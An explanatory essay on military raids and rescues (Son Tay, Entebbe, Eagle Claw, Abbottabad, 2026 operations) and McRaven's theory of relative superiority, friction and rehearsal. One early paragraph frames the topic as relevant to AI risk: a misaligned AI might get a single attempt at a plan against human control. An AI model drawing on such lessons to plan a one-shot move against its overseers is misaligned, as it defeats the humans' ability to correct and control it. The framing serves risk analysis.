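# Special operations that succeeded on their first attempt, and the role of rehearsal

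## What counts as a first attempt, and what counts as success

A special operation, in the narrow military sense, is a raid or rescue that a force prepares for one target and usually carries out once. Israeli commandos flew to Entebbe airport in Uganda in 1976 and freed more than a hundred hostages. American commandos flew to a compound in Pakistan in 2011 and killed Osama bin Laden. Neither force had attacked its target before or could count on a second attempt.

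Complicated projects often fail the first time. Rocket builders lose early rockets and programmers release software that crashes, and then they find the fault and try again. A raid can go wrong in at least as many ways, and armed opponents are trying to make it fail. Some raids have still succeeded the only time they were carried out for real, probably in good part because much less about them was new than the phrase "first attempt" suggests.

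### Two definitions of a special operation

William H. McRaven's *Spec Ops* defines special operations narrowly. The force must be specially trained, equipped and supported for a specific target, and destroying, eliminating or rescuing that target must be "a political or military imperative". McRaven, an officer in the SEALs, the US Navy's commandos, developed his theory of special operations in a 1993 thesis and later commanded the bin Laden raid. *The Abbottabad raid and the theory of special operations* (Wirtz, 2021) traces the thesis's influence on that raid.

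The official American definition is much wider. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Special Operations* (2014), a doctrine manual, lists twelve core activities. They include hostage rescue and direct action, which means short strikes and other small offensive actions to seize, destroy or recover something. They also include reconnaissance, civil affairs, humanitarian assistance abroad, and support for foreign armies and resistance movements. Asking whether years of advising a foreign army "worked first time" makes little sense, so the wide definition is not much use for this puzzle.

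McRaven defines a special operation by its preparation, whichever unit carries it out. He includes the 1942 bombing of Tokyo led by James Doolittle, though the airmen did not belong to any special operations force. He also notes that the eight historical operations behind his theory all had virtually unlimited resources and national-level intelligence, so any lessons they offer about first attempts are about attempts backed by a state.

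McRaven's definition fits some operations only loosely. In April 2026, American forces recovered the two-man crew of a fighter that Iran had shot down. No force could have trained for the particular mountains where one of the men was hiding, because nobody knew he would be there until he ejected. The rescue still belongs in the comparison because a force executed a new plan once, in hostile territory.

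### What is new in a first attempt

A first attempt is the first real execution of a particular plan against a particular target, even if people have done its parts many times before. A plan can be new in its parts (such as flying a helicopter at night, blowing open a door or searching a room), in how it combines them, or in its target. Most of the famous raids were new only in their combination and target.

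The capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 is a clear example. American forces had never attacked his house before, but in Iraq and Afghanistan American special forces had many times found a man, flown to his house in the dark and taken him away. The Aviationist (2026) reported that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the work drew on decades of experience in hunting terrorists.

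Sometimes a part is new too. The Son Tay raid of 1970 was an American attempt to free prisoners of war from a camp in North Vietnam. Its helicopter pilots had to fly at night, close behind a transport aircraft flying only ten knots above its stalling speed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Into Son Tay* (2018). The crews practiced this beforehand. John Gargus, the lead navigator, told Callie Oettinger that training records show 170 practices of various phases of the raid. Such practice makes a new part familiar before the real execution, but the target stays new until the force arrives.

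A raid gets one attempt mostly because defenders learn from it. After Son Tay, according to the mission's commander, the North Vietnamese closed their outlying camps and moved the prisoners into central Hanoi, so a second raid would have faced a far harder target. An operation that turns back early still counts as an attempt for the same reason. Operation Eagle Claw, the American effort to free the embassy hostages in Tehran in 1980, never reached the city, but it had lost the element of surprise.

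People who study the risks of artificial intelligence ask about these raids because each was carried out only once. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might also get only one try at its first plan against human control, since a failure would alert the people it was acting against. Whether such a plan could work without rehearsal depends partly on why the raids worked.

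### Friction

Putting the parts of an operation together can be hard even when each part is familiar. The standard explanation is friction, a term from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. In *On War*, he wrote, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He meant that accidents, errors and uncertainties accumulate until a force falls short of what looked easy on paper.

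He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover two more stages on a good road before night. At the next-to-last station there are no fresh horses, or only bad ones. Then the country turns hilly, the road is poor and it gets dark, and the traveller ends the day glad to have reached any lodging at all. An army has many more of these ordinary troubles, because it is made up of individuals and even the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay. Fog can also keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

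Clausewitz argued that friction in war is everywhere, unlike friction in a machine, which sits at a few points that an engineer can oil. Raid planners therefore cannot remove it by strengthening one weak part. Friction also works through chance, so they cannot list every problem beforehand and prepare for each.

Clausewitz thought that only the habit of war reduced friction, and that peacetime exercises were a weak substitute. He still valued them, because a soldier who has met a startling thing even once is already "half acquainted" with it. But he said the exercises must include some of the causes of friction, so that leaders practise their judgment and not just a routine. That could also describe a good rehearsal. McRaven built on the concept of friction, arguing that a small force can reduce it enough to gain relative superiority, a decisive advantage over a larger or well-defended enemy.

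### Forms of preparation

General training builds skills that a unit can use against any target. The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a manual for commanders and their staffs, describes one example, the battle drill, as an action that a group performs together quickly and without deliberating. A unit can rehearse a drill before it has a completed order, so this practice can begin long before anyone has picked a target.

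Specific rehearsal means practicing the actual plan for the actual target. Its several forms differ in the resources they require and in how much people can learn from them.

Rehearsing on a table model takes little time or equipment. Leaders gather round a small copy of the ground and move markers across it in the order of the plan. The Army manual calls the terrain model the most popular method of rehearsal. It is good at exposing misunderstandings about sequence and position, but it can't show whether a man with a heavy load can cross the courtyard in the time allowed.

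In a walk-through, the leaders walk the real ground, or similar ground, and act out their decisions without the rest of the force. The manual calls this a key leader rehearsal, and commanders often use it to prepare for a larger rehearsal.

Troops can rehearse on a mock-up, which is a physical copy of the target. If it is full size, an assault team can run through it repeatedly until its timing is consistent. How much this helps depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the copy matches the target in the respects that affect the outcome. For example, the position of a wall could matter a great deal, but its colour probably wouldn't matter at all.

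A full dress rehearsal includes every participating soldier and system. Under the Army manual, units rehearse on similar terrain, first in good light and then in poor visibility, and repeat the small-unit actions until they meet the standard. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, an older newsletter from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, also recommends matching the weather and time of day if possible, and allows for live ammunition. This type of rehearsal best tests coordination between units, such as whether the helicopters arrive when the ground force expects them, which separate practice may not reveal even if each team is excellent.

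A full dress rehearsal takes longer than any other form of rehearsal and gets harder as the force grows. It also endangers secrecy, because moving a large force attracts attention. The manual suggests that commanders sometimes rehearse under an altered plan, with different maps and radio frequencies, so that an observer would not learn the real one. For a raid that depends on surprise, each large rehearsal improves the execution but adds a chance that the enemy finds out.

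Rehearsal is also limited, whatever the budget, because troops practise against the target as their own side believes it to be. The manual describes a rehearsal as a coordination event and leaves analysis to war-gaming, in which the staff play out rival plans against an imagined enemy before the commander picks one. By the time of the rehearsal, the intelligence officer portrays the enemy according to a course of action that the commander has already selected. Rehearsal can show that the parts of a plan do not fit together, but a force can practise a plan thoroughly without discovering that its belief about the target is wrong.

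### Execution and purpose

A force succeeds in execution when it does what the plan required, with losses the planners would have accepted. It achieves its purpose when it gets the result the plan was meant to produce. The Son Tay force's purpose, according to a U.S. Department of Defense planning document, was to recover American prisoners of war from the camp. The raiders spent 29 minutes on the ground, one fewer than planned, and lost nobody, but the North Vietnamese had moved the prisoners four months earlier. *Son Tay raid remembered nearly four decades later*, a page from Hurlburt Field, an Air Force base in Florida, calls the raid nearly flawless in planning and execution but a failure in its primary mission, and both judgments seem right.

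An operation can also lose aircraft and still achieve its purpose. The bin Laden raid succeeded despite the loss of a helicopter. In the Iran rescue, some American aircraft failed on the ground and US forces destroyed them, as Task & Purpose (2026) reported, but both airmen got out.

The number of successful first attempts therefore depends on the standard used. Son Tay is strong evidence that a complicated plan can run almost as written on its first execution, but it is also evidence against the claim that such operations deliver what governments want from them. Rehearsal mostly affects execution, while achieving the purpose also depends on intelligence and luck.

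### The main operations

| Operation | Date | Force | Time to prepare | Rehearsal for this target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son Tay: rescue of American prisoners, North Vietnam | 20–21 November 1970 | 56 soldiers on the ground, 116 aircraft | June study to November raid | Table model, full-scale mock-up, 170 practices of various phases | Execution close to plan; no prisoners at the camp |
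| Entebbe: Israeli rescue of hostages, Uganda | 3–4 July 1976 | Commandos in four transport aircraft | About a week | One hurried run-through | Commandos freed more than 100 hostages |
| Eagle Claw: rescue of American hostages, Iran | 24–25 April 1980 | Eight helicopters, transport aircraft, an Army assault force | About five months | Separate parts, never the whole plan together | Force turned back at a desert staging site; eight servicemen died |
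| Bin Laden raid, Pakistan | 1–2 May 2011 | About two dozen men in two helicopters, others in reserve | Months of surveillance, weeks of practice | Full-size mock-up | Raiders killed bin Laden; one helicopter crashed |
| Absolute Resolve: capture of Maduro, Venezuela | 3 January 2026 | At least 150 aircraft | Months | Replica of the house | Troops captured Maduro; no American deaths, a few wounded |
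| Rescue of an F-15E crew, Iran | 3–5 April 2026 | More than 170 aircraft, some 200 troops | Hours for the pilot, under two days for the second man | Little time for any | Both airmen got out, at the cost of some aircraft |

The 2026 rows rest on thinner evidence than the Son Tay row. Most public information about those two operations came from American officials within days of the events. Defense One's *How ‘Absolute Resolve’ harnessed 150 aircraft and more* (2026) puts the number of aircraft at 150 in its headline and "hundreds" in its text. Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026) attributes to President Trump the claim that troops practised in an identical house, although Dawn's *Mock house, CIA source and Special Forces* (2026) also cites unnamed sources for detailed rehearsals. AFP's *'Incredibly dangerous'* (2026) shows that Trump also supplied the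 numbers for the Iran rescue.

How much anyone rehearsed for the rescues in Iran is uncertain. The Military.com report *'Planned and Rehearsed'* (2026) has the word "rehearsed" in its headline. But the pilot was rescued within hours, according to Axios' *Second crew member from F-15 downed in Iran rescued by U.S. forces* (2026), and any rehearsal specific to the second crew member's rescue had to fit into less than two days.

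Preparation time does not distinguish the successes from the failures. It ranged from hours to several months, and Eagle Claw, the one operation that failed in both execution and purpose, had one of the longer preparations. Its planners had about as much time as Son Tay's, but they never rehearsed the whole plan with all its parts together.

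## How a small force gains a decisive advantage: McRaven's theory

Clausewitz held that defence is the stronger form of war, and that an attacker's best answer is to bring as many troops as possible to the decisive point. A raiding force usually has neither advantage, since it attacks people protected by walls, nets or guards and brings fewer soldiers than they have.

In *The Theory of Special Operations*, McRaven (1993) set out to explain how small, specialised forces beat larger and entrenched ones, and he later turned the thesis into *Spec Ops*. Small Wars Journal (2025) credits him with the first sustained explanation of this. He argues that a small force can reduce friction because of its size. A large force suffers more friction because at some point a commander can no longer control all its parts closely.

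According to McRaven, an attacker gains relative superiority at a pivotal moment, must sustain it until the mission is complete, and will find it hard to regain after losing it.

### Five minutes at Eben Emael

On 10 May 1940, 69 German commandos attacked Eben Emael, a Belgian fort with 650 soldiers inside. McRaven calls it the largest fortress of its time. Its guns covered bridges over the Albert Canal that the German army wanted to use.

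The Germans landed gliders on top of the fort, which put them past most of its defences before the fighting began. They attacked the gun positions with shaped charges, explosives that concentrate their blast on one spot. McRaven judges that they had relative superiority within five minutes of the first engagement. The Belgians fought on for another 24 hours, but he thinks those first minutes had virtually settled the outcome.

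The garrison of 650 men still outnumbered the attackers by more than nine to one. This mattered little because the Germans only had to silence the guns and hold on until their army arrived. Their superiority was "relative" because it applied to one task, at one place, for a limited time.

The Germans did not achieve complete surprise. Johnson (1995) notes in *Beyond Surprise* that observers at air warning posts saw the gliders cross the border, which should have ruined the attack. He thinks the Germans kept some surprise only because nobody had used gliders that way before.

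McRaven later tracked down Rudolf Witzig, whom The Objective Standard (2011) calls the mastermind of the attack, and interviewed him in Munich about how the soldiers had planned and prepared. McRaven ranked the assault among "the most decisive victories in the history of special operations".

### How the graph works

McRaven presents the theory as a graph, with time on the horizontal axis and the probability of completing the mission on the vertical axis.

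The line begins at the point of vulnerability, where the enemy, chance and uncertainty begin to threaten the mission. It climbs as the force gets past each obstacle. McRaven warns that the pivotal moment is often the riskiest, because defences get tougher as the attacker gets closer. If the force overcomes the last obstacle, the line jumps, and it should then continue upwards until the mission is complete, provided that the force keeps its advantage.

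The area of vulnerability is the exposure that the force accumulates during the operation. *Why Special Operations?* (Schroden, 2020), a paper for the research organisation CNA, places it above the line, in the gap between the force's chance of success and certainty. A slow raid has a larger area because the gap lasts longer.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a force starts with a 40 per cent chance of completing its mission, jumps to 90 per cent when it gains relative superiority, and then needs 20 more minutes to finish. Its chance of success is 60 points short of certainty before the jump and 10 points short after it. If the jump comes after 5 minutes, the area is 60 × 5 plus 10 × 20, or 500. If it comes after 20 minutes, the area is 60 × 20 plus 10 × 20, or 1,400. The slower force goes through the same stages but has almost three times the exposure. Saving a minute before the jump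 reduces the area as much as saving six minutes after it, which is why McRaven wants the attacker to gain the advantage as early as possible. Schroden adds that it would be even better to arrange for the force to have it from the start.

McRaven drew these curves by judgement. A raid happens once, so nobody can count how often forces in the same position succeeded. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that the theory lets a planner assess an operation beforehand "not analytically, but kind of intellectually".

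The starting point is also a matter of judgement, so two careful analysts could draw quite different graphs of the same raid. In *Assault Airlift*, a master's thesis on how raiding forces travel, Damron (2017) reports that McRaven admits the point of vulnerability is arbitrary, and moves it back to the moment the force departs. At Eben Emael, that would add the whole glider flight to the area of vulnerability, including the minutes after the warning posts saw the gliders.

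Another reason to be careful with the rising line is that it describes a raid that is going well. Before the gliders took off, a sensible estimate of their chances would already have allowed for crashes and alert gunners. That estimate should rise if the gliders land safely and fall if they don't, but averaged over the possible outcomes, it should not change. The line climbs because the force survived one danger after another, so a planner who reads it as a forecast will be too confident.

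### Holding the advantage

At Eben Emael the commandos could stay in place and wait for the army, but the German rescue of Benito Mussolini in 1943 was harder to finish. Italian troops were holding the deposed dictator in a hotel on Gran Sasso, a peak in the Apennines. Otto Skorzeny, an SS captain, landed there with a glider force and took custody of him within four minutes.

At that point, McRaven says, Skorzeny had relative superiority but had not succeeded, because he still had to get Mussolini off the mountain and to Rome. McRaven credits his eventual success to his boldness and to the conventional troops who reinforced him. Damron adds that the Germans approved the plan even though they expected to lose about 80 per cent of the force. He says a parachute battalion from Rome helped to hold the position until they could carry out their third plan for getting Mussolini away, which left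 most of the assault force behind.

Sometimes keeping the advantage depends on one person. In 1941 Luigi Durand de la Penne, an Italian frogman, rode a manned torpedo into Alexandria harbour to attack the British battleship *Valiant*. He got past the nets, patrol boats and depth charges. Then the torpedo sank into the mud under the ship, and his partner lost consciousness and floated to the surface. Durand de la Penne spent forty minutes moving the torpedo into position alone, in a torn suit that let in cold water. McRaven uses the episode to illustrate Clausewitz's moral factors, which McRaven lists as courage, intellect, boldness and perseverance.

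A small force that loses its advantage is in serious trouble because it has too little firepower for an ordinary battle. McRaven writes that once it loses the initiative, "the stronger form of warfare generally prevails". Damron's example is the 2002 fight on Takur Ghar, a mountain in Afghanistan, where enemy fire trapped a SEAL team and then the force that flew in to rescue it.

### Six principles in three phases

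McRaven began with the US Army's nine principles of war and compared them with his eight cases. He kept simplicity, security and surprise, and dropped the others, including mass, the concentration of superior combat power, as one would expect in a theory of how small forces win. He then added repetition, speed and purpose, and assigned each of the six principles to the phase of the operation where it matters most.

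McRaven applies the principle of simplicity to planning. He wants planners to limit the objectives to the vital ones, since every extra task can cause delay. He also counts good intelligence as part of simplicity, because it reduces the unknowns they must plan around. Innovation counts too when it lets the force avoid an obstacle altogether, as the gliders did. The Objective Standard reports that he considered simplicity the most crucial principle and often the hardest to get right.

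Security and repetition are principles of preparation. Security mainly hides the timing of the attack and, to a lesser degree, how the force will arrive. McRaven assumes that the enemy is already guarding the target, so the aim is to keep him from knowing when to be most alert. Repetition means frequent, realistic rehearsal, which reduces the friction that comes from a force's own mistakes and from meeting a situation for the first time. The two principles conflict when a rehearsal is large.

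During execution the force relies on surprise, speed and purpose. It gains surprise through deception, timing, and attacking a weak point in the defences. Speed means moving so fast that the enemy's reaction doesn't decide the outcome. This limits the friction the enemy can cause, since an opponent who has no time to act can add few complications. Bergen (2014), a journalist who has written about McRaven's influence, explains purpose as the soldiers' complete commitment to the mission. People with that commitment keep working on the objective after the plan has started to go wrong, as Durand de la Penne did.

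McRaven draws the six principles as a pyramid standing on its point, with friction and the moral factors pushing on it from either side. A weakness in any principle could tip it over. The drawing does not show how much of one principle a planner should give up for another, such as how many extra rehearsals would justify a greater risk of discovery.

McRaven's principle of speed has a related rule of thumb that missions tend to get harder after about 30 minutes on the target, because surprised defenders recover, work out what is happening and call for help. In Bergen's version, the force should gain relative superiority in the first few minutes and complete the whole mission within half an hour. The Son Tay raid stayed just within this limit.

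Some of McRaven's other cases exceeded the half-hour limit. The Germans fought for a day at Eben Emael, and Durand de la Penne needed forty minutes for one step of his attack. But the extra time didn't help the defenders much. The Belgians had already lost the means to reverse the result, and the crew of the *Valiant* did not stop de la Penne while he was under their hull. The half hour is probably best understood as a rough guess at how long a typical defender takes to organise a response, so the limit should be shorter against a quicker defender and longer against a slower one.

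### Can a planner see the pivotal moment coming?

McRaven meant the graph to help people judge a proposed raid, so it matters whether they can identify relative superiority before they know the result. Historians can say that the first five minutes decided the battle at Eben Emael because they know the Belgians never recovered. If the garrison had driven the Germans off the roof that afternoon, those minutes would now seem like a good start to a failed attack. Damron also drew graphs for failures, including Eagle Claw and Takur Ghar, but only years after the operations.

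The best reply uses McRaven's remark about the last obstacle. Planners can list everything the defenders could use to stop the force, then estimate the point after which none of it would work in the time remaining. At Saint-Nazaire, where the British rammed a dry dock with a ship full of explosives in 1942, McRaven puts that point two miles short of the dock, before the fighting had begun. A staff officer with a chart and a fair idea of the German guns could have made a similar estimate in advance. This method works well when the obstacles are nets, guns and distances, but it is much less reliable when the last obstacle is a guard's decision.

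William Driver and Bruce DeFeyter tried to quantify relative superiority in a 2008 thesis on insurgency, which Schroden summarises. They score the government and the insurgents from 0 to 5 on intelligence (I), resources (R) and political room to manoeuvre (P). The government's strength is I² × R × P. The insurgents' strength is calculated the same way, except that their P is 5 minus the government's, so they gain room to manoeuvre as the government loses it. Relative superiority is the government's strength divided by the insurgents'.

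For example, a government with scores of 2, 5 and 3 gets 4 × 5 × 3, or 60. Insurgents with 4 for intelligence and only 2 for resources get 16 × 2 × 2, or 64. The formula expresses the idea that knowledge can make up for size, but the scores are rankings that somebody has to assign, and multiplying rankings doesn't turn them into measurements. Squaring the intelligence score is also a choice, and in this example it decides who is ahead. Still, a critic can see which judgement to dispute more easily in an explicit formula than in a curve drawn freehand.

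### Necessary by evidence or by definition?

McRaven says that relative superiority does not guarantee success but is necessary for it.

The second half of this statement may not be a finding. Relative superiority is a decisive advantage over the defender. If "decisive" only means that the advantage led to victory, then every successful raid had it by definition, and no case could show otherwise.

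The claim has more content if relative superiority means that the defenders no longer have a workable way to stop the mission, because a counterexample is then possible. A force could succeed by luck, without relative superiority, if it remained easy to stop until the last second but a sentry fell asleep or a gun jammed. Raids like that have surely happened, so on this reading "very helpful" would be more accurate than "necessary."

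A defender of McRaven can concede this without losing much. The theory's useful claims concern how forces gain the advantage and what happens to them afterwards. These claims can be tested against cases, which could have shown that large raiding forces do better than small ones, that slow raids do as well as fast ones, or that forces easily recover an advantage after losing it. McRaven's own cases provide only a weak test, since he chose mostly successes.

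The Son Tay raiders took the camp, but the intelligence had failed and the camp no longer held any prisoners. This supports the other half of McRaven's statement, that relative superiority is not sufficient. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Building upon McRaven’s Foundation* treats the six principles as purely tactical and lists intelligence, flexibility and coordination as principles for the level above. This change seems sensible, because planners who treat intelligence as part of simplicity may forget to check whether it is true when they consider whether it makes their plan easier to carry out.

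### How far the theory reaches

Schroden finds that later authors usually complain that McRaven offered *a* theory of special operations, not *the* theory, and that it covers only direct action. The first complaint is mostly about the title. McRaven answers much of the second in his opening chapter, where he narrows his definition and says that his cases are closest to direct action. But he also says there that he believes the theory applies across the whole official range of special operations. The critics are right to object to that claim, because eight assaults on defended targets provide little evidence about missions such as training a foreign army.

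Some of the rival theorists in Schroden's survey disagree about where the advantage comes from. Robert Spulak, writing in 2007, also begins with friction but attributes the advantage to the people. He argues that ordinary forces tend to choose people who follow orders well, while special operations forces select for flexibility and creativity and so cope better when events depart from the plan. The Doolittle airmen are evidence against selection being essential, since they were specially prepared but not specially selected. Modern raiders are usually both, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

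Wirtz would extend the theory to the dealings between political leaders and military commanders. McRaven's graph begins once a force is in danger, which is after the decision to send it.

### Getting the force home

Damron, an Air Force major, thinks McRaven concentrated on what happens at the target and neglected the journey back. He counts five of McRaven's eight cases as arguably "one-way missions", in which the attackers had no workable plan for getting out or did not depend on one. At Eben Emael, the commandos' survival depended on winning and on the army arriving. The Italians planned Alexandria as a one-way mission, and the British captured the divers. The three exceptions, Son Tay, Entebbe and the 1945 rescue at the Cabanatuan prison camp in the Philippines, were all meant to bring people home.

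Six of the eight cases come from the Second World War, and Damron argues that governments fighting for survival will accept losses that others will not. A modern government that destroys its target but loses the team may well consider the mission a failure. He therefore counts a mission as a success only if the force survives.

McRaven's graph can accommodate most of this. It ends at mission completion, and a planner can put that point at the home base. McRaven also recognized the danger. He used Gran Sasso to show that seizing the prisoner was not the end of the job, and Damron cites his observation that the rangers at Cabanatuan were most vulnerable during extraction. Still, the objection changes how planners should use the theory. If the mission ends at home, 30 minutes on the target may be a small part of the exposure, and a force can be far past its pivotal moment and still lose everything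 on the way out. Damron was arguing for better transport aircraft for special operations, so he had a reason to stress the journey, but his objection doesn't depend on the case for new aircraft.

### Reacting faster than the enemy

Johnson's *Beyond Surprise*, a thesis from the same naval school as McRaven's, offers another account of how a small force keeps its advantage. Johnson calls this advantage "cybernetic", after the theory of control through feedback. Each side sees what is happening, decides what to do, passes on the decision and acts, then the situation changes and the cycle repeats. A force that completes this cycle faster and more accurately than its enemy can stay ahead, even if the enemy expected the attack. Johnson thinks small units suit this method because they have short lines of communication, leaders who can decide for themselves, and soldiers who understand what the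 commander wants.

He tested the idea on four operations: a ranger raid on St. Francis in North America in 1759, Thomas Cochrane's naval attacks on the French coast in 1808, an American attempt to free prisoners near Hammelburg in Germany in 1945, and a SEAL raid on Paitilla airport in Panama in 1989. The successful operations had no strategic surprise and little tactical surprise, while the Hammelburg force had both and failed. At Paitilla, the SEALs lost relative superiority but regained it within a few minutes, in time to succeed.

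Paitilla fits poorly with the claim that a lost advantage is hard to regain, although the claim allows for exceptions. The longer operations pose a more serious challenge to the 30-minute rule, because Rogers' rangers and Cochrane's crew stayed ahead of potentially stronger enemies for long periods. Johnson concludes that an operation's length matters much less than the difference in reaction times.

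Johnson chose his four cases as illustrations, so they can't establish a general law. His theory also has the same weakness as McRaven's, because it is easy to assume after the fact that whoever won must have been reacting faster. Unlike relative superiority, though, reaction times can be measured with a stopwatch during an exercise.

The two accounts are closer than Johnson's title suggests. McRaven also thought it a mistake to treat surprise as the most important factor, and his definition of speed refers to the enemy's reaction. The accounts differ more over what a force should practise. McRaven's repetition mainly helps the force carry out the intended plan faster and more reliably. Johnson's model also includes repetitive practice, but it adds work on foreseeable contingencies, so that people can still decide quickly when the plan no longer fits the situation.

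## What rehearsal does: the Son Tay raid

The Americans who raided the Son Tay prison camp on the night of 20–21 November 1970 had practised both their intended plan and what to do if it went wrong. Their training plan and operation plan survive, as does a transcript of airmen criticising their own preparations nine days after the raid. These records show what the raiders practised and where it helped.

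### From photographs to live fire

In May 1970, American analysts studying reconnaissance photographs of Son Tay noticed rocks arranged in the letter K, which according to Air & Space Forces Magazine was rescue code for "come and get us". Brigadier General Donald Blackburn, who handled special activities for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led a study of whether a rescue was feasible. The planners dropped an early idea of placing troops in Laos beforehand because they feared the North Vietnamese would notice, according to an unsigned account on the history website Weapons and Warfare. They decided to fly from Thailand instead, and the Joint Chiefs approved the concept in July.

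The task group began work on 8 August, as the U.S. Army's *Operation IVORY COAST, a “Mission of Mercy”* records. Air Force Brigadier General Leroy Manor commanded it, and Army Colonel Arthur Simons would lead the men on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Son Tay Raid* (1995) describes their plan. A small helicopter would carry 14 soldiers into a clearing about the size of a volleyball court inside the camp, where they would free the prisoners. Larger helicopters would land outside with men to blow a hole in the wall and hold off reinforcements. Two transport aircraft would guide the force through the mountains in the dark.

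The CIA built the table model, code-named Barbara. Through special viewing equipment, the raiders could see the camp from any angle and under different phases of the moon. A participant recalls in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Son Tay Raid Transcript* that both aircrews and soldiers trained on it.

The full-scale mock-up at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida was crude, with cloth stretched between wooden posts. The planners intended the soldiers to build it themselves. The Joint Contingency Task Force's *Training Plan* allots 50 hours to making mock targets, sand tables and the mock-up, and counts the work as training because it would give the men "intimate knowledge" of the target. The plan also includes 83 hours of shooting, 60 of them at night.

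The planners set out 24 numbered practice flights. On the early ones, crews only flew in formation and refuelled, by day and then by night. Later flights added landings at the target, then passenger pickups, then emergencies. The crews would then fly a shortened mission containing every step, and finally the full-length mission. At the debriefing, one officer called this the "building block concept". Because the crews had already flown the parts separately, they had a better chance of knowing which part was at fault when something went wrong on a long flight.

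Soldiers and aircrews began practising the assault together on 28 September, sometimes with tracer ammunition and explosive charges, and held a full live-fire rehearsal on 6 October. Manor had found two periods with suitable moonlight, in late October and late November, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ruled out October because of talks with China. The force used the delay to keep rehearsing the basic plan and the alternative plans, according to Weapons and Warfare.

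### How much they practised

The often-repeated figure of 170 rehearsals probably includes many partial drills. According to the 1995 magazine account, the ground team got into and out of the mock-up 170 times, mostly at night, but Oettinger counts practices of different portions of the rescue. In the training plan, only the last of the 24 flights combined the full journey with the action at the target.

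The aircrews flew more than 1,000 hours in training. The 1995 account gives 268 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), while Amidon's *Groupthink, Politics, and the Decision to Attempt the Son Tay Rescue* gives 1,017 hours and 368 sorties. The sortie counts differ by exactly 100, so one is probably a misprint. Flights in the training plan averaged just under three hours per aircraft, which fits 368 better. In both accounts, the crews flew almost three times the 346 hours that the planners had budgeted up to mid-October.

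### What the practice changed

Trying out the real equipment exposed at least one fault that could have hurt the raid. The pilots of the Skyraiders, propeller-driven attack aircraft that would protect the troops from above, had expected to find the same model in Thailand that they had flown in Florida. The base there did not have enough of them, and the substitutes had the wrong radios for talking to the ground force. Air Force staff had told the base to hold back enough aircraft but had not considered the radios. Practice in Florida could not have revealed the problem because the aircraft there did not have it. The base then supplied a third version with suitable radios. In the Department of Defense's *Transcript of Notes Taken at Debriefing at SOF Headquarters* (1970), a Skyraider pilot, Major Rhein, said the mission probably succeeded partly because the pilots had been able to fly these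 aircraft beforehand.

The task group also fitted the guide aircraft with infrared equipment and added a navigator. These aircraft normally cruised at about 250 knots at low level but had to fly at 105 so that the helicopters could keep up. Practice at that speed may have prompted these additions, though the planners might have foreseen the need without it.

Practice also let the planners measure timing instead of guessing it. A guide aircraft had to light the camp with flares just before the helicopters arrived. In the first practice assaults, the crews dropped small parachutes instead of flares, and observers on the ground judged the position and timing of each drop. On the night of the raid, the flares fell at 2:18 and the small helicopter landed at 2:19. The time on the ground is harder to compare with the plan, because the raiders had expected to spend some of it loading weak and sick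 prisoners.

Other actions had to be automatic because there would be no time to think. The pilots of the small helicopter, Major Herbert Kalen and Lieutenant Colonel Herbert Zehnder, made 31 practice descents at night into an 85-foot clearing among trees. A paper in the task group's files recommends abandoning the helicopter inside the camp, although it could have taken off again. The paper argues that a take-off would complicate the training, require more hovering at the most dangerous moment and blow debris at the prisoners. It adds that the operation would be more reliable if the crew knew they had to land as fast as possible "no matter what".

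The raiders also learned enough about one another's tasks to take them over. In comments after the raid, which Oettinger quotes, Manor stressed that each man knew his task under each contingency. They could learn this without knowing where they were going, and most of them first heard the name Son Tay a few hours before take-off.

The planners set aside two of the numbered flights to practice recovering people after an accident, either on the way or at the target. The helicopters would land or use a hoist, and the Skyraiders would help direct the rescue. This practice proved useful on the journey home, when a missile damaged an F-105 protecting the force and its two crewmen bailed out over Laos. Skyraiders covered the area, and two of the raid's own helicopters picked the men up.

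The operation plan gave the soldiers on the ground three alternates, called Blue, Red and Green. Its list of contents is dated 28 August, about two weeks before the mock-up was due to be ready, so the planners apparently had the alternates in mind from early on, rather than adding them after a rehearsal went wrong.

### The wrong compound

The helicopters began taking off from Udorn, in northern Thailand, at 11:10 p.m. Navy aircraft dropped flares near the port of Haiphong to draw the attention of the North Vietnamese air defences. Over Laos, an unidentified aircraft approached the helicopters at their altitude and scattered them. They got back into formation and refuelled on schedule. The crews knew how to do this from their training, in which each early night flight was supposed to include at least two rendezvous and four join-ups.

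Another compound, labelled "Secondary School" on American maps, stood a few hundred metres south of the prison. It looked similar in the dark, and the canal beside it looked like the river beside the prison. The formation headed towards it by mistake. According to Marine Corps Air Station Miramar, the crews realised this at the last second and turned north. But Lieutenant Colonel Warner Britton, busy preparing to land, did not see the helicopter ahead of him change course. He landed at the school with Simons and 22 other soldiers, about two-fifths of the ground force.

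At the prison, the leading helicopter destroyed the guard towers. Kalen and Zehnder then brought their helicopter down through trees about twice as tall as expected. The landing threw a gunner out of the door without injuring him and broke the flight engineer's ankle. It also wrecked the helicopter, which the raiders had already planned to blow up.

The second troop helicopter carried Lieutenant Colonel Elliott Sydnor and his men. Its pilot realised that Britton had landed in the wrong place and switched to Plan Green, the plan for the loss of one helicopter. Weapons and Warfare reports that the door gunners then fired on the buildings Plan Green assigned to them, and the pilot landed a hundred yards from the south wall. He told Sydnor that the other helicopter was missing. Sydnor grabbed the equipment harness of the officer beside him, told him that Plan Green was in effect, and had his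 radio operator notify everyone else.

Simons's men had meanwhile come under fire from soldiers they took to be Chinese or Russian. They believed they killed more than a hundred, though a count made in the dark during a fight of a few minutes is not very reliable. Britton flew back and collected Simons's men. Manor thought they had been there no more than five minutes when they realised the mistake.

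Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the wrong landing extremely fortunate, because otherwise the troops at the school would probably have attacked the raiders at the prison. If so, luck as well as rehearsal helped the raid here. Plan Green allowed the assault on the prison to continue without Simons's group.

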